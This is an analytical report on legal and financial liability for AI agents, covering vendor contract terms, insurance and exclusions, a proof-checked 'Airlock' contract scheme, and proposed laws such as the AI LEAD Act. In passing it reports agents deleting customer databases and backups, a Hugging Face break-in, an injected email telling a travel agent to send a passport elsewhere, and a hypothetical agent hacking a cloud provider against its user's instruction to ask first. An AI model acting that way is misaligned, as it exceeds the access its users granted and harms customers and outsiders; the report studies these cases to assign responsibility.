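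Service credits need similar attention. The law firm Mallesons lists seven negotiated positions, from credits that leave every other remedy available to credits that replace them all. In one intermediate position, the credit is the only financial remedy unless the loss exceeds an agreed threshold. In the worked example, a 25% credit as the only remedy for a failed safeguard would pay the company $2,500. With a $50,000 threshold, the company could claim damages and recover the full $120,000 allowed by the cap.

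Vendors will probably ask for a high threshold because they like credits, which are small and predictable. They may also propose that the customer choose between the credit and damages within a set period. Mallesons notes that customers typically resist this deadline because they may not yet know how much they have lost.

### How often customers get these terms

There appears to be no count of how many contracts contain these clauses. Nearly all the caps in the 16,140 business software agreements discussed earlier were one times fees, which suggests that higher caps are rare. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* reports that sophisticated buyers are pushing for performance warranties, audit rights and liability tied to outcomes. Vendors are resisting some of this, but the firm sees a slow shift in deals where AI does critical work, more of which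 now include accuracy thresholds and duties to fix poor output. The firm advises both buyers and sellers, which makes its account more credible than most, but it gives no figures. Faegre Drinker says such protections are uncommon in contracts for off-the-shelf agents.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says even large companies routinely accept liability terms from the leading model developers that they would refuse from any other vendor, because there are so few developers to choose from. Lander & Rogers expects customers to get better terms from smaller companies that build on those models. But a small company probably can't pass its obligations on to the model developer, so it may promise a customer $4 million that it can't pay.

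A model contract doesn't necessarily favor the customer either. In October 2025, GitLaw's *Launching the Agentic MSA* announced a free contract template for AI agents, adapted from Common Paper's documents. The announcement quotes a software executive who complains that standard contracts don't settle who is liable when an agent makes a bad decision. GitLaw wrote the template for companies that build agents, and its terms on this point favor them. The template treats the agent as a tool and makes the customer responsible for all business decisions, including those carried out through the agent.

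The accompanying advice recommends the usual twelve-month cap and exclusion of lost profits. It also recommends that customers indemnify the vendor for misuse, which includes failing to maintain the required human oversight. The company in the worked example would be no better off under these terms, even though they were written specifically for agents.

### Making some breaches impossible

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to prevent an agent from breaking certain contract terms. The parties write those terms as conditions that a computer can check. The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through tools named in the contract. Before it uses a tool, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the conditions will hold throughout the action, whatever the outside world does in response. The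 Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and runs the action only if the proof is correct.

In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a trip and obtain a visa. Three conditions must hold at every moment:

- *spent* ≤ €2,000, including fees
- *recipients of the passport* ⊆ {the consulate}
- *rating* ≥ 7 out of 10 for every hotel booked

The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the agent can't prove the third condition, and the Airlock rejects the booking. The agent then has the hotel rated, and it scores 5. Later, the agent receives an email telling it to send the passport to a different address, and the Airlock rejects that too. In both cases the required statement is false, so no valid proof of it exists, and the Airlock doesn't need to detect the conflict of interest or the malicious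 email.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold even if the agent is malicious, and they have a version of the work in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A customer could use a condition such as "an up-to-date copy of every live database always exists". The agent could still delete duplicates and test data, but the condition would cover every command that could destroy the last copy. A ban on "delete" might miss a command to recreate the whole environment, as Amazon's Kiro reportedly chose to do.

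The guarantee holds only if the proof checker and the Airlock's software work and the agent can't bypass the Airlock. PocketOS's agent, for example, would have needed to be blocked from sending Railway a command directly. The contract must also express what the parties actually want. Where a condition needs judgment, such as whether a hotel is good enough, the parties appoint an "expert", which can be an AI model, and its answer counts as true even if it is mistaken.

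The description of each tool must also be accurate. At Railway, a single command deleted both PocketOS's database and its volume-level backups. If the tool had been described as leaving the backups intact, the agent could have given a valid proof and still destroyed both. After such an error, the parties would still have to argue about liability, but they would know who was responsible for the false description, because the proposal records who answers for each assumption.

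It may be hard to persuade companies to use this method. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that writing a formal contract takes substantial work, although they expect reusable templates to help with common operations such as payments. They develop the method for one agent under one contract. A coding agent that can run almost any command would be much harder to describe in a contract than a travel agent with five tools.

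### Money staked in advance

The travel contract also places €300 in escrow. The agency receives the money, without needing the family's approval, once the agent proves that the hotels are booked and the consulate has granted the visa. If the visa is refused or time runs out, the family gets the money back. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes similar payments through smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that release money when set conditions are met.

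Escrow protects the fee but not the customer's other property. In the worked example, it might return $10,000 to a company that has lost $4 million. Xu would also let an agent use its reputation as collateral. This reputation is a score based on the agent's past work, and it would fall if the agent defaulted. That could make it harder for an unreliable agent to find work, but it wouldn't pay to replace the customer's database.

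A vendor could instead deposit money to cover its agent's mistakes. Setting aside $300,000 for each of 10,000 customers would tie up $3 billion, but if one customer in 1,000 needed the money each year, annual claims would come to only $3 million. A vendor is unlikely to lock up a thousand times its expected annual claims when it could share a smaller fund among its customers, roughly as an insurer does.

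### Performance guarantees

The nearest thing to a guarantee of an AI system's performance is insurance. CSIS describes aiSure, a policy that the reinsurer Munich Re has offered since 2018. Munich Re and the insured agree on a target accuracy or error rate for a particular use, and the policy pays if the system falls short. Munich Re did its own evaluation of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it insured. A vendor could use such a policy to back a promise to its customers.

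This suits a narrow task with many similar decisions but works poorly for a rare database deletion, which would hardly change the error rate.

### What ordinary insurance covers

A company whose agent causes damage may already have some insurance. Cyber policies cover losses such as business interruption and data recovery, while liability policies cover claims by others. Many policies don't mention AI and so may cover it by default, which insurers call silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the insurance study that GovAI summarized, says that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. Its lead author works for a company that sells explicit AI cover. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry call warnings about this exposure overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

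Silent cover may not pay out after an agent deletes a database. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that most cyber policies require a specific security event, such as an intrusion. An agent may cause the same loss without such an event, by using access the customer gave it. CSIS cites advice that security chiefs check how their policies define "user", because a definition limited to employees and contractors might leave out the agent.

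So far, cyber insurers are mostly clarifying their policies instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal. QBE, for example, says it still covers a conventional cyber incident if AI led to it. But some insurers are discussing exclusions for failures that affect many companies at once, and some may treat a costly decision by an agent "acting as designed" as outside cyber cover.

General liability insurers have gone further. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording, now offers several exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) explains that one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. In the earlier sprinkler example, an agent destroyed $2 million of a shop's inventory. The shop would normally look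 to the building company's general liability policy for that money, but this exclusion would probably remove the cover. The shop might then be unable to collect its full judgment, and the vendor's indemnity from the company would be worth less too.

The insurer W.R. Berkley has a still broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policies. CSIS quotes it as applying to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose cover just because a claimant alleges it used AI.

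Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a review of state filings found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, 2,369 of them already in force. These are records of wording that insurers may use, not of policies that contain it. AIG, for instance, has obtained the option to exclude generative AI but said it had no current plans to do so. In July 2026 ISO confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

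### Policies written for agents

A few companies sell insurance that expressly covers AI failures. CSIS reports limits of up to $25 million from Armilla AI and $50 million from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Either limit is large enough for the $4 million deletion, but the customer would have to check what triggers payment. Testudo's policy, for example, is triggered by litigation, so it might cover the $1 million that the company paid its own customers, but probably not the cost of restoring the database. AXA XL's AI extension covers companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not those that use someone else's service, such as ChatGPT.

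Some policies also exclude failures that originate in the underlying model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends this exclusion for now, because three developers supply more than 80% of the business market and one fault could produce thousands of claims. This would leave a serious gap for a customer like PocketOS, whose coding agent came from one company and its model from another. The insurer could argue that the model caused the deletion, and the customer would blame a badly configured token. According to the study, such disputes are often impossible to settle without proper logs.

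Insurers may require evidence of safeguards before they sell a policy. AIUC combines its insurance with a standard, AIUC-1, and independent audits in which testers try to make the agent leak data or act dangerously. Fortune (2025) reports that the price of the insurance depends on how safe the system is. To be certified, an agent must reach set scores in tests repeated every quarter. ISO 42001, an older international standard for managing AI, requires testing but sets no minimum score. Insurers can write policies that let them refuse claims from a company that has lost its certification.

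Some insurers don't require a certificate. Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script* suggests that insurers ask how a company keeps agents out of systems outside their scope and whether it has written down what agents must not do. A customer that has negotiated a list of prohibited actions could use it as part of its answer.

These requirements could lead vendors to make safer agents even where liability doesn't. An insurer that pays a customer can usually take over the customer's claim against the vendor, but the vendor's liability cap still applies, so the claim gives the vendor little reason to improve its agent. The vendor would have a stronger reason if customers needed a certified agent to get affordable insurance. Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. Schwarcz and Wolff, in research cited by CSIS, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced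 their security requirements inconsistently.

### How the limits compare with possible losses

The table compares a $50 million policy with losses discussed in this and earlier sections. It assumes that one policyholder is responsible for the whole loss and that no exclusion applies.

| Loss | Size | Share the policy could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Database deletion in the worked example | $4 million | All of it |
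| Hypothetical loss at one large customer | $200 million | 25% |
| Delta's claim against CrowdStrike | $500 million | 10% |
| Hypothetical faulty update at 10,000 customers | $40 billion | About 0.1% |
| AIUC's scenario of a severe AI event | $100 billion | 0.05% |

Separate policies for each customer wouldn't solve the problem of the faulty update. Each customer's $4 million loss would be well within its policy limit, but insurers would owe $40 billion at once. The exclusion for model failures is meant to avoid this kind of loss.

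The model developers have more cover than this, but not nearly enough for the last two rows. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that sources disputed the figure, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. Anthropic had already agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, five times OpenAI's reported cover.

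Insurers are preparing for claims in the millions of dollars over AI agents that escape their developers' control, the Financial Times reported in October 2026, according to 金融界's *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article. After incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, insurers and their lawyers were examining whether they would have to pay. One concern was that people might sue executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei over their models' behavior. Insurers could then have to pay under directors' and officers' policies, but these protect the executives and would not directly compensate a customer for a deleted database.

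*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that a large company could have billions of dollars of cover for its agents by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. It predicts that private insurers will cope with catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions, but that governments would have to provide most of the money beyond that.

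## What laws have been proposed?

As of early December 2026, none of the bills described here is law. Some proposals would stop courts from enforcing vendors' standard terms, while others would create liability that a contract can't remove. A few deal with losses so large that no vendor could pay for them, whatever its contract said.

### Refusing to enforce standard terms

Fortnow and Kim recommend that courts stop treating the standard terms of AI products as contracts, at least until AI has its own regulations. A vendor could still enforce its license and its rules on use, such as limits on which devices may run the software. Its disclaimers, liability caps and arbitration clauses would have no effect. Ordinary commercial and tort law would apply instead, and companies would be strictly liable for malfunctions, meaning they would have to pay even if they had been careful.

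In the worked example of a $4 million database deletion, the company recovers at most $120,000 under standard terms. Under this proposal, it could claim the $300,000 it spent restoring the data, plus any lost profit and customer claims against it that the vendor should have foreseen.

The main objection is that some customers would rather have a cap and a lower price. For the earlier hypothetical vendor with 10,000 customers, removing the cap would add $3,880 a year to each customer's price. Fortnow and Kim answer that customers don't really choose the cap, because they seldom read the terms and can't negotiate them. Their answer is convincing for consumers, their main concern, but less so for a company with a procurement department. Such a company could still negotiate a cap, since the proposal covers only take-it-or-leave-it terms.

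Kim has since proposed a more selective test in *Adhesive Terms and Liability for AI Agents*. A court would first ask whether a term asserts the company's property rights or takes away rights the other party already has. It would then identify the nature and cause of the harm. Terms that assert property rights could apply to harm suffered by users, but the company would be strictly liable for harm to third parties.

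This test would probably allow a rule against using an agent to break into other people's systems, but not a clause making the user responsible for everything the agent does. However, vendors could rewrite the second kind of clause to look like the first. For example, "You may not run the agent without reviewing its actions" is a rule about using the vendor's software, but it also shifts the blame to the user. Looking at the cause of the harm may partly solve this problem, because a court could disregard the rule if a review would not have prevented the loss.

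Newman and Sawicki would also void some one-sided terms and penalize companies that keep using them. They don't expect better disclosure to help, partly because research has found that people shown an unenforceable term become more likely to believe it is enforceable. Voiding a term doesn't always stop companies from using it. California has refused to enforce noncompete agreements since 1872, but employers have kept putting them in contracts and workers have kept obeying them.

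They focus on combinations of terms because banning only one may achieve little. Suppose an agent destroys $2,000 worth of files for each of 10,000 consumers, whose contracts waive class actions and cap damages at $100 each. If a state banned only the waiver, the consumers could sue together but recover at most $1 million of their $20 million loss. A bill from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley on the misuse of data has this weakness because it would void only arbitration clauses and class-action waivers.

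Newman and Sawicki suggest fines or a presumption that the company is liable for using void terms, but they leave the details open. A vendor could object that it often can't know in advance whether a term is void, since the same liability cap may be enforceable against a bank in New York but not against a consumer in Germany, and that a fine for guessing wrong would discourage vendors from using lawful terms. Legislators could address this by listing the prohibited terms and limiting the penalties to consumer contracts.

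### A warranty against known defects

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, proposed a narrower rule in its *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* (2010). A company that supplies software for money would warrant that it knows of no material hidden defects in the software. No contract could exclude this warranty. It would extend to everyone in the normal chain of distribution, so a customer might be able to use it against a model developer it has no contract with.

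Suppose a vendor's tests showed that its agent deleted files without approval in 0.4% of runs, and the vendor did not disclose this. A customer that lost its database could sue the vendor for breaking its promise, even if the contract said "as is". If the vendor had published the figure, the defect would not have been hidden. The rule encourages disclosure, though a vendor might satisfy it with a long system card that few customers read. It also gives vendors a reason to test less, because they are liable only for defects they know about.

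In 2009 Microsoft and the Linux Foundation jointly asked the institute to delay the project. Software companies worried that, because nearly all software ships with known bugs, they would face lawsuits over which ones were material. Robert Hillman and Maureen O'Rourke, the law professors who led the drafting, answered that the law already penalizes sellers who conceal known defects, and that a company could avoid liability by disclosing them.

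The institute kept the warranty, but its principles are only recommendations. Courts have rarely cited them, and no state appears to have enacted the warranty. A legislature that revived the warranty for agents would also have to stop vendors from capping damages for breach, because otherwise the company in the worked example would still recover only $120,000.

### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, introduced in September 2025 by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, is the federal bill that deals most directly with vendors' contracts. It would let people sue the developer of an AI system for careless design, inadequate warnings or a false express warranty. The developer would also be strictly liable if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous. The bill defines "developer" to include any company that designs or produces an AI system, so it should cover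 agent vendors as well as the companies that train the models.

Several definitions would help people harmed by agents. The definition of a system's design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", which makes it harder for a vendor to argue that it never designed the agent to delete anything. The definition of harm includes financial injury, which negligence law often leaves out. An express warranty is defined as any material, positive statement about the product, with no requirement that it be part of the bargain. An advertisement claiming that an agent asks before deleting files might count even if the contract has a merger clause.

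Section 201 of the bill would make a term unenforceable if it waives a right, forbids a forum or procedure, or "unreasonably limits liability". A clause that keeps customers out of court would probably be unenforceable. But the bill doesn't define an unreasonable limit, so a liability cap of twelve months' fees would not automatically fail. Courts would have to decide case by case which limits are unreasonable, as British courts have done with their own reasonableness test since 1977.

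Section 201 also doesn't mention indemnities, so a vendor could argue that making a customer pay the vendor's legal bills moves liability to the customer without limiting it.

The bill may help businesses less than its headings suggest. It defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation, but its section on lawsuits gives the right to sue only to attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. If "individual" means a human being, a company whose database an agent deleted could not sue under the bill. The company might still sue under state law and argue that section 201 makes the liability cap unenforceable, because that section also covers limits on liability under state law.

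The National Law Review warns that the bill would apply to lawsuits filed after its enactment even if the harm came earlier, which raises questions of fairness and due process. The objection is strongest for liability caps, because vendors set past prices assuming that courts would enforce them. Congress could fix this by applying the bill only to harm that occurs after enactment.

PolicyRisk's bill tracker still listed the AI LEAD Act as "Introduced" in late August 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first, and Durbin, one of its sponsors, is retiring.

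### The SAFE AI Act and other bills

The SAFE AI Act is a newer proposal from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), this discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The sponsors seem to have cases like the Hugging Face break-in in mind. A customer is not a third party, so the customer in the worked example would probably still have to rely on its contract.

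Much would depend on whose intention counts. If an agent broke into a server on its user's instructions, the user intended the break-in but the developer didn't. Hashim and colleagues' main criticism is that most of the bill wouldn't take effect for 18 months. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), states could adopt stronger protections in the meantime and afterwards.

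Congresswoman Lori Trahan has separately proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

Two model bills for state legislatures, both from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, would restrict developers' use of contracts to avoid liability. One (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would make the developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It would also bar liability waivers and forced arbitration, and void contracts that require others to indemnify the developer. The other would treat these models as products and void business contracts that shift a developer's liability onto someone else.

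If the vendor in the earlier sprinkler example were one of these developers, voiding the indemnity would reduce its customer's bill from $2.2 million to $600,000. The vendor could object that the customer accepted the risk in return for a lower price. The Future of Life Institute's findings emphasize the ability to test and safeguard the underlying model, which a customer doesn't have. That answers the objection well when the model is at fault, but not when the customer gave the agent too much access. The customer would still pay for its own 30% of the damage.

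The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would instead shield developers of the most powerful models from liability for critical harms. A developer would qualify if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. This would protect the developer more than a contract could, because a contract can't bind people who didn't agree to it. The best argument for the bill is that developers would publish more about safety in return. But a developer that caused harm through carelessness could owe the victims nothing if it had published the documents.

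In Europe, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps the withdrawal left. One concern is that the new Product Liability Directive may not cover harm that agents do during testing, because it applies to products that a company has put on the market or into service.

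| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on the contract |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | In the Senate since September 2025 | Makes waivers and unreasonable limits unenforceable |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Creates liability to third parties, who are outside the contract |
| CLAIM Act | Proposed in October 2026 | Makes it easier for third parties to sue |
| Future of Life Institute bills | Templates for states | Void indemnities and other terms that shift a developer's liability |
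| Illinois SB 3444 | Introduced in February 2026 | Gives developers protection that no contract could |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn | Would have made fault easier to prove |

### Negligence or strict liability?

Legislators who create new liability must decide whether the victim has to prove carelessness. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), compares the options using a hypothetical case. The paper reports discussions among a group of lawyers from government, universities, law firms and companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta.

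In the case, Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y. She tells it to ask before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. One night she asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. The agent needs a document with her details, but the cloud provider that stores it, Z, is down for maintenance. The agent recognizes that hacking Z is high-impact, but it reasons that Alice is asleep and the class may fill up, so it hacks Z without asking. Z suffers more downtime, and the agent accidentally publishes other people's documents, which leads to identity theft.

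Z and the other victims would face problems at nearly every stage of a negligence claim:

- **Duty.** Y could foresee that a careless vendor might harm outsiders. But a duty to Z might amount to a duty to the whole world, which courts are reluctant to impose.
- **Breach.** Y may have tested its agent properly, the browser tool did what the agent told it to do, and Alice gave a sensible instruction. The group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user".
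- **Causation.** The agent's written reasoning suggests that a better instruction from Alice would have made no difference. But such reasoning isn't always a faithful record of why a model acted.
- **Remoteness.** Hacking a company is an extreme way to book a class, so Y could call it unforeseeable. The victims would answer that everyone knows agents do unforeseeable things.

Everyone may have taken reasonable care, in which case the victims would bear the loss. Under strict liability, they could claim from any company in a defined group, such as the model developer, Y and any business that deployed the agent. The companies would then divide the cost among themselves. Alternatively, the law could make one company pay first and let it recover contributions from the others.

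The group disagreed about whether strict liability would be an improvement. Some members worried that liability would have no clear limit, because an agent can cause harm in many ways. They also thought that users might become careless, and that a vendor that invested in safeguards would be treated like one that hadn't. Others replied that even careful companies release agents knowing they are unpredictable. Strict liability doesn't make safeguards pointless, since a vendor with fewer accidents pays less.

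Strict liability would make vendors pay for the harm their agents cause even when the vendors were careful. Suppose a vendor takes all the care a court would expect, but its agent still causes outsiders $3 million of harm a year. The agent is worth $2 million a year more to its customers than it costs to supply. Under negligence, the vendor owes nothing and keeps selling a product that does more harm than good. Under strict liability, it would have to charge customers a total of $3 million a year more to cover the harm, and they would stop buying. If the agent were worth $10 million a year more than it cost to supply, customers would keep buying at the higher price, and the victims would be compensated.

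The case for strict liability is therefore stronger for harm to outsiders than for harm to customers, who can choose permissions and keep backups. IMDA mentions compromises such as limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, capping total liability, or covering only victims within one or two "hops" of the agent. A one-hop rule would presumably compensate Z but not the people whose identities were stolen, who could do even less to protect themselves. Another compromise would keep the negligence standard but presume the company was at fault unless it proved otherwise.

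IMDA expects companies with more bargaining power to keep using contract terms to shift liability onto others. Making vendors strictly liable would do little for a customer that has agreed to indemnify its vendor, so a law that introduced strict liability would also need to restrict indemnities.

### Losses that no company can pay

None of these rules can make a vendor pay more than it has. One solution is to require vendors to carry insurance, as most countries do for drivers. A vendor would have to show that it had, say, $25 million of cover before it could sell an agent with access to other people's systems.

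Compulsory insurance would help victims of moderately large accidents, and insurers might demand better safeguards. But the requirement works only if insurers will sell the policies, and many are now excluding AI. If nobody will insure a type of agent, the requirement bans it. Supporters could reply that some agents should stay off the market until an insurer is willing to cover them. A more cautious legislature could set the first minimum within the coverage already on sale, which reaches about $50 million, and raise it as the market grows.

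For risks that insurance cannot cover, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Developers would pay them after causing a smaller accident that could have been much worse, and the amount would reflect the catastrophe they risked.

Suppose a developer releases an agent with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $100 million. If there is also a 10% chance that the same flaw causes a smaller accident and a successful lawsuit, the punitive award would have to be

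$100 million ÷ 0.1 = $1 billion

for the developer to face the full expected cost in advance. If the smaller accident did $5 million of damage, the award would be 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A multiple of nine would give only $45 million here.

American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would like legislatures to allow them without such conduct, but a statute can't override the constitutional limit. The size of the award would also depend on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. The right award would be $10 million if that probability were 1 in a million, and $100 billion if it were 1 in 100. But leaving the risk out of the calculation amounts to treating it as zero.

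Standard terms often exclude punitive damages, so these awards would mostly go to third parties. Hugging Face would be a more likely claimant than PocketOS.

A third proposal is based on American nuclear liability law. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear plant carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions together provide around $16 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes something similar for developers of the most powerful AI models. They would have to carry insurance, and they would be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a limit. Only the developers would be liable, so victims could not sue the businesses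 that used the model.

Limiting liability weakens the incentive to be careful, whether the limit is in a law or a customer's contract. Trout replies that insurers would monitor the developers and press for stricter regulation. Members of a shared fund would also have a reason to watch each other, since each would pay for the others' accidents. But the United States has more than 90 reactors and only a handful of leading AI developers. If five companies had to provide $16 billion, each would owe $3.2 billion, and the fund would still cover only 16% of the $100 billion scenario described earlier, leaving taxpayers or the victims to bear the rest.

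### Who would bear the cost?

A large vendor might be able to manage the cost of unlimited liability to customers. In the example with 10,000 customers, full compensation adds about 3% to the price. A vendor with ten such customers has the same average cost per customer but could not survive a single accident. Each year it has about a 1% chance of owing $4 million, more than three times its $1.2 million revenue. It would need insurance, and a high compulsory minimum for coverage could keep it out of the market.

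Exempting small vendors would leave their customers with the weakest protection, and a large company could sell its riskiest agents through a small subsidiary. A better compromise might be to base the required cover on what the agent can do. A two-person company would then need very little cover to sell an agent that drafts emails, but much more to sell one that controls payroll databases.

Developers that publish their models' weights for anyone to download can't withdraw a faulty model, see how people use it or charge each user for the risk. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would still make them liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version of the model for five years. Some would probably stop publishing weights, which would leave customers more dependent on the few companies whose terms they already can't negotiate. In the bill's defense, it covers only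 catastrophes and exempts universities, and a developer that can't recall a model has more reason to test it first.

The AI LEAD Act could shift some of these costs to customers. If a developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, section 302 would let the victim hold the business that used the system liable to the same extent as the developer. The business could then seek reimbursement from the developer, but it would face the same obstacle as the victim. A small retailer that built its agent on a free model from abroad could end up with all the liability of the model's developer.
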